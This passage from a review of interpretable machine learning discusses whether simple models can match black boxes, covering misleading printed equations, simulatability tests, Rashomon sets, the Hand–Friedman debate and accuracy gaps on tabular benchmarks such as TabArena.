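When x₂ is −2 and the other variables are 0, the equation gives −3.2, but the true function gives −0.6. The hidden EBM can learn the bend at zero, so the model may predict well where its printed equation is badly wrong. The text also lists a fourth variable as excluded, although the EBM could still use it.

This separation is common among the evolved models. Eight of the ten that Singh and colleagues highlight have a display that the coding agent optimized separately from the predictor. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, the highest scorer in the table, uses gradient boosting to predict many cases at once but prints a short equation. Another prints an additive description but adds a correction from a hidden random forest. By Rudin's standard, these printouts are post-hoc explanations, which can misdescribe the model.

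The tests can miss this because they measure interpretability and accuracy on different data. On simple artificial data, the hidden part may have little to correct, so the printed equation is nearly right, but on real data the hidden part may account for much of the prediction. Some of the questions are also scored against the true function instead of the fitted model, so a model can pass them by printing a good description of the data. A stricter test would fit each model to real data and compare its printed equation with its own predictions.

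Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can understand, and leave that question for later studies with users. There is reason to expect the two to differ, because a language model that does long sums without mistakes could easily simulate a regression with 500 weights, while people in the New York experiments struggled with eight.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

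A language model may also answer correctly without using the text. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), using models that classify text, for example by guessing someone's occupation from a short biography. They asked language models to predict each classifier's output, with or without an explanation of how the classifier worked.

Explanations made only a small difference for three of the four language models, and the fourth showed a different pattern. On several datasets, a language model matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs when given only the task and the class names. Poché and colleagues chose the test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them. Always giving the true answer would score 50%, so a score of 70% requires reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The researchers suspect that the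 language models mostly solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Hiding the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class 0", creates a different problem, because an explanation can score well just by helping the language model work out what the labels mean. The researchers tested a deliberately empty explanation, which contained only the association between Class 0 and the concept "surgeon", and nothing about how the classifier recognizes surgeons. It scored higher than every real explanation in the comparison.

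One partial remedy is to subtract the score a simulator gets without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one simulator with explanations and another without them, and uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. If the simulator with explanations matches 90% of a model's outputs and the other matches 85%, the explanations get credit for 5 percentage points. Subtracting removes the benefit of the simulator's prior knowledge, but an explanation that gives away the labels would still get a high score. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including such an explanation in every comparison as a warning sign.

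These experiments used text and fairly small language models, so the results may not fully apply to tabular data. The questions in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* are harder to answer from prior knowledge because variables called x₀ and x₁ have no meaning outside the test. With real variable names, a language model could guess that a larger apartment costs more without reading any formula. Both studies did have the problem of giving away answers.

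### The same models in a different order

Even measures without these flaws can disagree about which model is more interpretable. Molnar and colleagues applied their three measures to models that predict the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from eight variables:

| Model | Variables used | Interaction strength | Main-effect complexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with two levels | 1 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
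| Linear regression | 8 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Support vector machine | 8 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Random forest | 8 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The tree is the simplest model by number of variables, and linear regression is the simplest by interaction strength. By main-effect complexity, the tree is the worst of the four, behind even the random forest. A prediction from the tree takes at most three checks, all on the same variable, but its predictions move in four flat steps, which count as a complexity of 3. The forest averages many trees, which makes its curves smoother, so a few sloping lines are enough to approximate them. In Singh and colleagues' tests on other data, a two-level tree and ordinary regression scored almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.69.

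The choice of measure also changes how much accuracy an analyst appears to give up for interpretability. If the analyst measures interpretability by the number of variables and picks the tree, switching to the random forest reduces the error by 31%. If the analyst measures it by interaction strength and picks the linear regression, switching to the random forest reduces the error by only 6%.

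## Why might a simple model predict as well as a complex one?

The best model in a restricted class cannot predict more accurately than the best model in a larger class that contains that class. But an analyst has to estimate either model from limited data, and which estimated model predicts better depends on the number of cases and how noisy the outcomes are.

### Noise, approximation and estimation

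The average squared error of a fitted model on new cases has three parts:

expected error = noise + approximation error + estimation error

- Noise is variation that the inputs cannot predict, such as the effect of a seller being in a hurry. No model can remove it.
- Approximation error is the shortfall of the best model in the class. A straight line for age has some if historic buildings gain value.
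- Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the analyst has to find that best model from a limited sample.

Restricting a model's form can only raise its approximation error, but it usually lowers its estimation error. For least squares, the estimation error is roughly the noise variance times the number of parameters, divided by the number of cases. Suppose a simple model has five parameters and an approximation error of 0.05, while a flexible model has no approximation error but behaves as if it had about 100 parameters. The table gives their expected errors for noise variances of 1 and 4.

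| Cases | Simple, noise 1 | Flexible, noise 1 | Simple, noise 4 | Flexible, noise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.063 | 1.250 | 4.100 | 5.000 |
| 1,900 | 1.053 | 1.053 | 4.061 | 4.211 |
| 7,600 | 1.051 | 1.013 | 4.053 | 4.053 |
| 100,000 | 1.050 | 1.001 | 4.050 | 4.004 |

The two models tie when the flexible model's extra estimation error equals the simple model's approximation error:

noise variance × (100 − 5) / n = 0.05

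With a noise variance of 1, the two models predict equally well at 1,900 cases. The simple model predicts better with fewer cases, and the flexible model predicts better with more. With a noise variance of 4, they predict equally well at 7,600 cases. Noise also limits how much better the flexible model can predict. With unlimited data, the simple model's error is 5% higher than the flexible model's when the noise variance is 1, but only 1.25% higher when it is 4.

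The example puts the flexible model at a disadvantage in one respect, by fixing it at 100 effective parameters. In practice, analysts use cross-validation to decide how closely a flexible model should follow the data, and with 400 cases they would choose a much smoother version.

Counting parameters can also mislead. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that some algorithms predict new cases well even though they are not limited to simple models and do not sacrifice any fit for simplicity. Classical theory gives a reason to expect simple model classes to generalize, but it does not strictly imply that complex ones will fail. The size of a tabular foundation model is a poor guide to how badly it will overfit 400 new rows, because training on other tables has already set its parameters.

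### Interpretability as a constraint

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply this reasoning to interpretability without defining the term. They assume only that someone has marked some models in a class as interpretable, and that software picks the model with the lowest training error, either from the whole class or from the marked models. Their conclusions therefore hold whether the marked models are small trees, short formulas or anything else.

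They consider yes-or-no predictions and measure the capacity of a class by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that models in the class can classify perfectly however the cases are labelled. It is 6 for weighted sums of five variables and 501 for weighted sums of 500. If the number of cases far exceeds the capacity of the whole class, estimation error is small whether or not the search is restricted to interpretable models. The restriction then brings little benefit, and it reduces accuracy if the best model is not interpretable. With a moderate amount of data, the restriction may reduce estimation error by more than it adds in approximation error, and so improve the predictions. Requiring interpretability can therefore lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged, so studies that report a loss do not contradict studies that report none.

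Dziugaite and colleagues add a caveat that favors complex models on clean data. In general, the guaranteed limit on estimation error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the capacity of the class and n is the number of cases. If the class contains a nearly perfect model, the limit can shrink in proportion to C/n, which is much faster. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, and a complex class with a capacity of 100 contains a nearly perfect model, while an interpretable class with a capacity of 25 does not. Ignoring constants, the limit is 100/10,000 = 0.01 for the complex class and √(25/10,000) = 0.05 for the interpretable one, so the complex class has the tighter guarantee despite its larger capacity.

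Software may fail to find an accurate interpretable model even when one exists. Suppose an apartment sells quickly if it is small and central, or new and close to a school, or cheap and renovated. Computer scientists have shown that no fast method can learn every rule of this form, three lists of conditions joined by "or", unless a widely believed conjecture is false. A fast method does exist if it can write its answer in a longer form, as a list of three-part conditions that must all hold. But with 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 64,000 such conditions to choose from, and few people could read the result. This is a worst case, and search methods for scoring systems can handle many practical problems. Still, a simple model may be inaccurate because the software missed a better simple model.

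The analysis also assumes that analysts decide which models are interpretable before looking at the training data. An analyst who fits ten kinds of model and then keeps the one that looks most readable violates that assumption.

### Rashomon sets

The error formula describes the best model in each class, but a class usually contains many models that are almost as good. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a margin θ of the lowest in its class, and the Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the class:

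Rashomon set = all f in the class with loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of the class

Suppose a class has 1,000 possible scoring cards. The best card is wrong 10% of the time, and 40 of the cards are wrong at most 11% of the time. The ratio for a margin of one percentage point is then 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to define a trade-off as the case where the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large set probably does contain one. They first prove this for an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex class. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 gives a 99% probability that the lowest training error in the sample is close to the lowest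 true error among all 100,000. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models.

"Simple" here means only that the class has few members, so each of the 526 models could be a tree with thousands of leaves. A second theorem uses "simple" in a sense closer to the usual one. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model causes only a small change in its loss. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of a certain radius that fit inside it, so a larger set guarantees more simple models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates this argument with polynomials, where each ball of complicated curves contains at least one curve of lower degree.

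The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. If the best complex model has a simple neighbor, and neighbors have similar losses, then that simple model is nearly as accurate whether the set is large or small. The assumption is also hard to satisfy with models that people can read. Trees, for example, can approximate almost any function, but they may have to be enormous to do so. One of the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues list covers functions that are constant within each of N regions, as a tree's predictions are. With d variables, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes twice as many regions with one variable but 1,024 times as many with ten.

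Semenova and colleagues used 38 public classification datasets and a margin of five percentage points. They estimated the ratio among trees with seven levels by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. They also ran five algorithms, ranging from logistic regression and single trees to random forests and boosting. Wherever the ratio was large, all five had similar accuracy, within about five points, and were about as accurate on new cases as on the training data. The algorithms sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small, too. The researchers suggest that if several standard algorithms do about equally well on a dataset, searching for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile.

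The "large" ratios in these experiments were about 10⁻³⁷ percent. A random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ trees to have a 99% chance of including a good one, so the first theorem cannot explain the results. The ratios are this small largely because they count every way of labeling a tree's leaves. A full tree with seven levels has 128 leaves, which can be labeled yes or no in 2¹²⁸ ways, nearly all of them absurd. The ratio can help compare datasets, but it is not the probability that a simple model exists.

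Whether a simple model predicts as well as a complex one also depends on how large a difference in accuracy we ignore. On the breast cancer data, Breiman's single tree made twice as many mistakes as his random forest, but the two count as equally good if we ignore differences of up to five percentage points.

### How noise makes room for simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large for data about people because outcomes such as re-offending or falling ill are partly random. They argue that this randomness leads analysts to simple models in four steps.

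1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. Its error rises to 26%, and the variance of its loss (counting each mistake as 1) rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. More variable losses allow more overfitting. With 1,000 cases and a million good models, the same change loosens the guaranteed limit on the gap between training error and true error from about 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points.
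3. Analysts notice the overfitting in cross-validation and switch to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. It also chose fewer trees for gradient boosting.
4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. The researchers prove this for trees of increasing depth, assuming that good trees have clear majorities in every leaf and that some variables are nearly useless. They also found it on 19 datasets.

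For ridge regression, they prove that adding random noise to the inputs has the same effect as a stronger penalty on the weights and raises the ratio. In another experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted all the good trees with up to four levels. On average, the count rose as they flipped more outcomes.

Noise in the outcomes is one reason a simple model may predict about as well as a complex one. If chance flips a share ρ of the outcomes, the difference between any two models' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a complex model is wrong 10% of the time and a simple one 14%. With 20% of outcomes flipped, the rates become 26% and 28.4%, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4. With a margin of three points, the simple model now falls within the Rashomon set. It makes 9% more mistakes than the complex model, compared with 40% more before.

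Semenova and colleagues conclude that black boxes are not likely to be more accurate in fields such as criminal justice, health care and lending. They acknowledge that support for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes more from experiments than from a tight set of theorems. Their results mostly concern simple error rates and may not extend to losses that a single extreme case can greatly affect.

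### Large sets with no simple model

Several steps of this argument can fail. The fourth step compares models only with the best in their own class, so the ratio can be high even when that best model predicts badly. For example, a class with just two models, one that predicts yes for everyone and one that predicts no, has a ratio of at least 50% however badly both predict. The evidence that the simpler class predicts well enough comes from the cross-validation in the third step, and an analyst who has that evidence needs the theory only to justify looking for something even simpler.

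A Rashomon set can also be huge and contain no model with few variables. In the earlier example of 100 noisy indicators of one hidden economic force, the best forecast from any 90 indicators is almost as accurate as the best from all 100. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 indicators, and each gives a model in the set. But forecasts from only five indicators are clearly worse. Whether the set contains a simple model depends on how simplicity is defined, because the best forecast uses all 100 indicators but is easy to describe, since it gives them equal weight.

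More data also weaken the argument. In the table of expected errors, the flexible model eventually has a slightly lower error even with the higher noise. On data without noise, the argument may not apply at all, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* notes that the effect may be weaker there. In chess endgames, for example, the rules determine the result exactly, and Jung and colleagues' linear models predicted it poorly.

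When every model so far is wrong 30% of the time, an analyst often cannot tell whether the errors come from randomness in the outcomes or from a pattern that all the models miss. Agreement between a random forest and a logistic regression is decent evidence of randomness, because they make different kinds of mistakes. It is weaker evidence if both lack an important variable, or if nobody has tuned the forest properly.

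### An illusion of progress?

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), Hand, a statistician who worked on credit scoring, argues that complex methods gain little over simple ones and that the gain often disappears in practice.

Hand first argues that adding inputs to a model brings diminishing returns. Suppose every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other input. The first input explains 25% of the variation. The second adds 8 percentage points, the third 4 and the fourth 2.5, because each new input mostly repeats information in the earlier ones. Hand then took ten public datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with a weighted sum, with the best published result for each. The older method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best result's improvement over always guessing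 the most common class.

The second part is about change over time. Hand used data on personal loans from a British bank. He fitted a linear model and a decision tree to 2,500 early customers and tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its advantage faded at about the 40,000th customer. Outcomes were known only after two years, so this is also about when the bank could first have used either model. Hand argues that the broad patterns simple models capture tend to last, while the finer ones soon change. The definition of default can also change. If a bank starts counting borrowers as defaulting after four months of missed payments instead of three, the finer details of the old model describe the wrong outcome.

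Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, a reply printed with the article, interprets the results on the same ten datasets differently. Friedman, who developed gradient boosting, notes that the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the datasets, and nearly six times as many on one. On that dataset, the error rates were 8.3% and 1.4%, compared with 76% for guessing, so the linear method still achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing. Friedman thinks the ratio of errors is the measure that matters, because a post office whose software misreads twice as many postal codes has twice as much misdirected mail to handle. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepts this for postal codes, which hardly change, but would not put much trust in a cut in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% where the population is shifting.

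Friedman also argues that error rates don't reflect some of the benefits of flexible models. If an apartment has a 90% chance of selling within a month, a model that estimates 60% makes the same yes-or-no prediction as one that estimates 90%. The difference matters to anyone who needs the probability itself or a ranking of apartments.

Friedman agrees that changing populations are a serious problem but doubts that old methods handle them better. Modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they follow the data, and an analyst who expects change can use more smoothing than the amount chosen by cross-validation. Hand replies that this helps only if the analyst knows roughly how much smoothing to add. The exchange supports a weaker claim than the article's title suggests, namely that simple models are a sensible default when the future may differ from the data in unknown ways. A flexible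 model with strong smoothing may do just as well.

Other replies tested the claim about diminishing returns. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, constructed an example with four inputs, where one explains 11% of the variation in the outcome, two explain 33%, three 56% and all four 100%. He argued that invented examples can support either side and asked for more evidence from real applications.

Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, compared one-level trees, which use a single variable, with the best two-level trees on 15 datasets. The second level added less accuracy than the first on ten datasets, which Holte takes to confirm Hand's claim. On four others it added more, and on one of those it raised accuracy from 66% to 87%. Holte advises starting with the simplest model and moving to complex ones only if it proves unacceptable, since nobody can know in advance how much the simple model will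 capture.

*Comment* (2006), a reply to Hand, adds that the nature of credit scoring pushes lenders toward simple techniques, or at least limits the advantage of sophisticated ones. Hand's strongest evidence also comes from lending, where customers and competitors react to every change. Friedman notes that scientific and engineering problems tend to be more stable and have more complicated boundaries between classes, so complex models may keep more of their advantage there.

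### One story among several

The Rashomon argument raises a problem for anyone who wants to learn from a simple model. If many models fit equally well, the readable one an analyst happens to choose is only one of several possible accounts. Breiman made this complaint about simple models in 2001, and a large Rashomon set makes it more serious.

Suppose floor area and number of rooms each have a correlation of 0.5 with price and of 0.95 with each other. These four linear models, with all variables standardized, predict almost equally well:

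| Weight on area | Weight on rooms | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.24 |

The first model gives area and rooms equal weight. The second and third each leave one of them out, and in the fourth, extra rooms lower the predicted price. All four are short and easy to use, but a seller who saw only one of them could not tell from it that the others exist.

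Black boxes have the same problem, and they are also unreadable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. It cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which a variable's effect was positive in one model and negative in another with nearly identical accuracy, and no test could predict when this would happen.

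Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see the variety mainly as an opportunity. An analyst can search the good models for one that is fairer, or one in which extra rooms never lower the price, without losing accuracy. Software can now list every good model for some classes, including small decision trees and, according to *VAR* (2025), generalized additive models. An analyst can then report the range of a variable's importance across the whole set. In the four models above, the weight on rooms runs from −0.14 to 0.50, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting any single weight.

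How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to understand. A borrower who asks why a bank refused her a loan needs to know how the bank's model works, and that explanation is still true if other models are equally good. She might still object that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. A researcher who wants to know what buyers pay for cannot rely on one model, however readable, unless the other good models give the same answer.

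## How large is the accuracy gap on benchmark datasets?

In theory, an interpretable model can predict worse than, as well as, or better than a black box, depending on the data. Researchers test how they compare in practice using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of datasets for testing many methods under the same conditions. The findings range from "no strict trade-off" to leaderboards with interpretable models far below the top. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies compared different models and summarized the results in different ways.

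### Comparisons that seem to disagree

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven types of GAM with a linear model, a decision tree and five black boxes (a random forest, two gradient boosting programs and two neural networks) on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model in a search that took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

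A few datasets on which a GAM predicts more accurately than a black box are enough to disprove a strict trade-off, in which the more interpretable model is always less accurate. Black boxes could still be more accurate on average.

An older comparison, from 2022, used 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and a much narrower definition of an interpretable model. Only decision trees, sets of rules and logistic regressions with at most seven nodes, rules or coefficients qualified. The best black box on each dataset was usually a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network, and it did better than the best small model on 69% of the datasets. The difference was small on most datasets, but the black box led by a very large margin on a few, and the small model was far ahead on a few others. The black boxes' advantage tended to be larger when a straight boundary separated the two outcomes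 poorly.

The researchers also trained small models on the best black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. This narrowed the gap slightly, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. The study left out GAMs, which are strong interpretable models, and gradient boosting, which is a strong black-box method.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) systematically reviews published results from 143 papers, covering 430 datasets. Neither GAMs nor neural networks were consistently better on RMSE, R² or AUC. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more variables, but their advantage narrowed over time. Such a review covers far more applications than a benchmark, but it has the weaknesses of the original papers, including the uneven tuning that Efron warned about.

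### Two ways to keep score

The most useful figures come from a benchmark that applies a common procedure to every model. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks. The researchers removed duplicates, artificial data, images in table form, datasets with fewer than 500 training rows and datasets whose outcome nobody would need to predict in practice. They also removed datasets where the new cases come from a later period or an unfamiliar group. For most methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random combinations of settings. Some of the researchers develop methods on the leaderboard, but they took the range of settings for the explainable boosting machine (EBM) from its developers.

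The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair of methods, and the method with the lower error wins. The ratings then give the expected share of wins:

expected wins of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The scale has no natural zero, so Erickson and colleagues gave a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000.

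Elo depends on how often a method wins and ignores the size of each win. A model that beat another by an AUC of 0.001 on all 51 datasets would have a far higher rating, although few users would notice the difference. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report "improvability", which is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's own:

improvability = (model's error − best method's error) / model's error

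The error is 1 − AUC for yes-or-no outcomes and RMSE for numeric outcomes. For outcomes with three or more categories, it is log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The published figure is the average over all datasets.

Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, so its error is 0.100. If the best method has 15% less error, its error is 0.085 and its AUC is 0.915. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the EBM ranks 900 correctly and the best method 915. The table applies the same calculation to four tuned models, including LightGBM, a popular gradient boosting program. The last column is only an illustration, because the averages combine datasets with very different errors.

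| Tuned model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability | AUC if the best method has 0.915 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1450 | 77% | 9.0% | 0.907 |
| EBM | 1236 | – | 15.0% | 0.900 |
| Random forest | 1150 | 38% | 15.9% | 0.899 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 882 | 12% | 31.4% | 0.876 |

LightGBM has a clearly higher Elo rating than the EBM and should win on about three datasets out of four, but in the illustration its AUC is only 0.007 higher. The EBM should still win on four or five datasets out of 20, so a study of that size could easily find exceptions to a strict trade-off even though LightGBM is better on average.

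Improvability also overstates how much accuracy an analyst gives up by choosing an EBM. The "best method" is whichever of 44 entries had the lowest test error on each dataset, and nobody could reliably pick it in advance. Even the highest-rated entry, an ensemble of neural networks, has an improvability of 6.4%.

A tuned EBM has a higher rating than a tuned random forest, which counts against the traditional trade-off chart. The EBM's average improvability is only slightly lower, which suggests that it wins more often than the forest but by smaller margins.

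### Averages hide a wide range of gaps

Scores vary widely between datasets. In this table, the first four rows give the AUC (higher is better) and the last two give the RMSE (lower is better). All the named models are tuned. The "best" column gives the best score of any single type of model, including averages of several tuned versions. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores.

| Outcome | Rows | Linear | EBM | Random forest | LightGBM | Best | EBM's improvability |
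|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed loan payments | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 1% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.838 | 0.844 | 3% |
| Driver accepts a coupon | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.844 | 0.852 | 23% |
| Satisfied airline passenger | 129,880 | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 64% |
| Medical insurance costs | 1,338 | 6,085 | 4,500 | 4,641 | 4,525 | 4,499 | 0% |
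| Noise from an airfoil, in decibels | 1,503 | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 1.48 | 1.07 | 45% |

On the insurance data, an average of several EBMs scores best, so the interpretable model has no accuracy gap. On the airfoil data, the best method, a tabular foundation model, has just over half the EBM's error. The average gap of 15% describes neither case well. In the 2022 comparison, which used different models, a few datasets also accounted for most of the gap.

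How large a gap looks also depends on the unit. The EBM trails the best method by 0.045 on the coupon data and by 0.009 on the airline data. But measured by improvability, the airline gap is almost three times the coupon gap, because the best method makes so few ranking errors on the airline data that even a small difference means eliminating most of the EBM's errors. Hand and Friedman had the same disagreement about error rates.

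For numerical outcomes, R² makes the gaps look smaller than RMSE does. The airfoil noise levels have a standard deviation of about 6.9 decibels, so an RMSE of 1.96 corresponds to an R² of about 0.92 and an RMSE of 1.07 to about 0.98. A researcher could report either that the black box nearly halves the error or that both models explain more than 90% of the variation.

Researchers who ignore small differences will find even fewer gaps. Semenova and colleagues used a margin of five percentage points of accuracy in their work on Rashomon sets. With a margin of 0.05 in AUC, the EBM would match the best method on all four binary classification datasets in the table. Elo ratings, by contrast, count even tiny differences as wins. On the diabetes data, the EBM gets a win over LightGBM for a lead of 0.001, although each model's score typically varies by more than 0.02 from one split of the data to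 another.

### Which interpretable model?

Many studies use linear regression to represent interpretable models. In the illustration based on TabArena's averages, this choice accounts for most of the apparent accuracy gap. Linear regression has an AUC of 0.876 and LightGBM has 0.907, and an EBM closes more than three quarters of that gap. Much of the linear models' shortfall comes from fitting straight lines, which a GAM does not have to do.

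*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and included no black-box models. It left out simulated datasets because many of them came from exact formulas, which could favor methods that search for formulas. When the outcome was a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. Characteristics of the dataset, such as how close to linear its relationships were, helped predict which method would do best.

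For yes-or-no outcomes, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods, and dataset characteristics were little help in choosing one. TabArena's scores fit this pattern. Tuned linear regression has almost twice the EBM's error in predicting the strength of concrete (8.16 against 4.43) and the price of diamonds (1,143 against 614). But tuned logistic regression scores slightly higher than the EBM in predicting who attends a fitness class (0.818 against 0.810) and who gives blood (0.747 against 0.743).

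One likely reason is that a yes-or-no outcome provides less information about the shape of a curve than a number does. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks cases. If risk rises with age but levels off in old age, a straight line gets the size of the risks wrong but still puts patients in the right order. Even the simplest models may therefore do well in a study with mostly yes-or-no outcomes, while models that fit curves have a clear advantage in a study with numerical outcomes.

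The size of the gap also depends on which methods count as interpretable. Billa and colleagues include k-nearest neighbors, which predicts from the most similar past cases, because its procedure is transparent. The tuned version of this method has a rating of only 607 in TabArena. Averaging over all methods counted as interpretable would make the category look much weaker than its best members.

At the other extreme, researchers can make an additive model more accurate by adding terms until few people could read it. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a GAM with smooth curves and a term for every pair of variables. They tested it on the 300 datasets of another benchmark, TALENT, and compared its results with those TALENT had published for other models. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 at predicting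 categories. On average, however, it was only slightly more accurate than a basic neural network, so here too a good rank can reflect a small difference in accuracy.

Dimitriadis and colleagues consider the fitted curves and heat maps interpretable, and most of the shapes they show make sense. But an all-pairs model has 190 pairs with 20 variables and 1,225 with 50, while the GAM for pneumonia patients used only 10 pairs. Although the all-pairs model is additive, a reader could not take in all of it, so its accuracy is weak evidence about GAMs that people can check term by term.

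### Which black box, and how well tuned?

Whether a study finds an accuracy gap can depend on which black box it uses. EBMs would probably match or beat a random forest, but they would trail the best method on almost every dataset. In TabArena's 2025 results, a tabular foundation model had the lowest error on 29 of the 51 datasets, and an EBM on two. The foundation models led on 29 even though TabPFNv2 and TabICL could not run on every dataset. Where one of them could not run, Erickson and colleagues gave it the score of a default random forest.

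Tuning matters almost as much:

| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Improvability, default | Improvability, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 21.0% | 15.9% |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 9.0% | 7.8% |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have practically the same rating. Tuning raises LightGBM's rating by 244 points but the EBM's by only 34. An analyst who compared only the default versions could reasonably conclude that interpretability reduces accuracy very little, but would find a clear gap after tuning both. CatBoost, another gradient boosting program, is already strong without tuning, so not every black box looks weak at its default settings.

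The accuracy an analyst gives up by choosing an EBM over LightGBM depends on whether they have time to tune the models. A small organization with no time for tuning gives up less than a company with a large data science team. The EBM also needs little tuning, because its default settings already come close to its best performance.

### When the entry is an average of several models

Most TabArena entries average the predictions of eight fits of the same model. The software divides the training data into eight parts and leaves out a different part for each fit. Erickson and colleagues found that all models scored worse with a single split, and that methods which already average many models internally then ranked relatively higher.

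An average of additive models is still interpretable. Suppose one EBM adds 10,000 to an apartment's price for a balcony and another adds 14,000. Their average adds 12,000, whatever the apartment's other features are. The analyst can average every curve and heat map in the same way and get a single model of the same form, just as averaging eight linear regressions gives one linear regression.

The eight EBMs may select different pairs of variables, and the merged model must include a heat map for every pair that any of them used. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average is exactly additive only if the software averages the log odds rather than the probabilities. Averaging the probabilities 50% and 90% gives 70%, while averaging their log odds gives 75%. An analyst who wants a readable model can average the log odds, but its accuracy may differ slightly from the benchmark's if the benchmark averaged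 probabilities.

An average of eight decision trees with different splits is a small forest, and a reader would have to follow eight paths to understand one prediction. If a benchmark reports such an average as a "decision tree", the score overstates the accuracy of a single tree that fits on a page.

The leaderboard also has entries that combine models with different settings. Combining raises the EBM from 1236 to 1292 and LightGBM from 1450 to 1532. RealMLP, a neural network, gains much more, rising from 1349 to 1569 and moving to the top of the table. With one tuned version of each, RealMLP leads the EBM by 113 points, and with combinations it leads by 277. Comparing an ordinary EBM with the top of the leaderboard therefore partly measures the benefit of combining many models.

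### Larger datasets, new groups and later periods

Flexible models should gain more from extra data, and the systematic review supports this for neural networks and GAMs. But the TabArena examples show that the relationship is loose. The EBM nearly matches the best method on data from 150,000 borrowers but falls far behind on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. Unexplained variation in the outcome probably accounts for much of this difference. Whether a borrower misses payments depends on many things that lenders don't record, while the sound of an airfoil depends on physical conditions that the experimenters controlled.

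Random splits of a table also test only one kind of new case. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that range from about 100 to a million training rows. Some of its tests use cases from a later period than the training data, and others use groups absent from the training data, such as new hospitals or customers. A random split would put rows from the same customer in both the training and test data, so a model could do well by recognizing the customer. On two grouped datasets, switching to random splits substantially changed how the models ranked.

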